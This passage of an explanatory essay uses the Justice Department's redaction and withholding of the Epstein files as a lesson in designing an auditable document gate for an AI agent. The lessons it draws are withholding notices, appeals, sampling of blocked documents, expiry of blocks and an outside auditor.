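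The Justice Department made this kind of mistake too. In November, a House committee criticised it for exposing victims and described claims that it had blacked out too much, including the names of alleged co-conspirators, according to the Associated Press' *House Oversight Committee criticizes Trump administration over release of Epstein records* (2026). Katie Phang, a podcast host who is suing the department, has pointed to a document with Epstein's email address blacked out. The department's protocol told reviewers not to redact his email addresses, so that looks like a plain error.

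The Associated Press' *US Justice Department watchdog to review Epstein files release* (2026) reports that in March the department released more files, which it said it had mistakenly withheld. They contained uncorroborated accusations against President Trump, whom critics had already accused the department of protecting. An honest mistake and a cover-up can look the same to outsiders. The best way to tell them apart is a record, made at the time, of who withheld each document and why.

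The record has to include documents that nobody formally blocked. The law required a written justification for every redaction, but a reviewer who tagged a document as a duplicate or as irrelevant did not have to write one. Rye (2026), in *The Justice Department Wrote Down How to Make the Epstein Files Disappear*, argues that most of the unpublished pages were withheld this way, with no public record. Rye has no count to prove it, and the department attributes much of the gap to deliberate over-collection and duplicate files. The weakness is still real, and an agent can easily reproduce it. If the agent logs only the documents it rejects as sensitive, the log will omit any it skips as "not relevant".

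Lawyers have a procedure for challenging this sort of decision, which starts with the privilege log. Each entry must let the opponent assess the claim without revealing the privileged part. As Grimm explained in Victor Stanley, if the opponent objects, the withholding side must then produce evidence for every element of the privilege. If it can't, it must hand the document over. If it can and the opponent still objects, the judge may read the document privately. An organisation can use a shorter version:

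1. The agent tells the user that it left something out, and gives the type of document, its date, its owner and the rule that applied.
2. The user asks for the document and explains what it is for.
3. The owner releases it or names the fact that makes it sensitive, within a fixed time.
4. The reference reviewer settles any dispute, and the gate applies the answer to every copy.

The notice should go to the user, never into the briefing. In a few cases, such as an investigation into the user, even the document's existence is secret, so the notice should go to the reference reviewer instead.

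The time limit matters because a late answer can be as bad as a refusal. If the purchasing manager negotiates on Friday, a release on Monday is useless. The organisation also has to decide what happens when the owner doesn't reply. A request from a colleague with an ordinary business reason could go straight to the reference reviewer's deputy. If the recipient is outside the organisation, the document should probably stay blocked until someone answers.

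Appeals will reveal only a small share of wrongly withheld documents, since people rarely ask for documents they don't know about. The better of the two gates in the earlier cost example blocked 7,920 documents, half of them harmless. If employees won 30 appeals, the organisation would learn of only 30 of the 3,960 mistakes. A random sample of 200 blocked documents would contain about 100 harmless ones, which is enough to estimate that roughly 43% to 57% of all blocked documents are harmless. The sample would also show which rule or keyword caused most of the false alarms.

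Documents that the gate couldn't read need to be sampled separately. The Justice Department withheld foreign-language pages and files that its review system couldn't open. Blocking such files is a sensible first step, but someone who can read them eventually has to look at them, or they will stay blocked permanently.

A block should also end when the reason for it no longer applies. The Epstein law allowed the Justice Department to withhold material to protect an active investigation only if the withholding was narrow and temporary. Similarly, a block on the plan to close an office could expire the day the closure is announced. When a rule changes, the builder should rerun the gate on documents that were already blocked. The Justice Department decided partway through that it no longer needed to redact certain people's names, but it applied the change only to later documents and acknowledged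 that inconsistencies probably remained.

It also helps to let somebody outside the process read what the gate has withheld. The Justice Department let members of Congress read unredacted files, and some said it had wrongly blacked out portions, according to ABC News' *Lawmakers who reviewed unredacted Epstein files blast DOJ over blacked-out names* (2026). In a company, the reader could be an internal auditor whose performance review doesn't depend on preventing leaks. The auditor should report the number of wrongly withheld documents and the typical wait for an appeal alongside the number of leaks. If managers hear only about leaks, they will keep asking the builder to block more.
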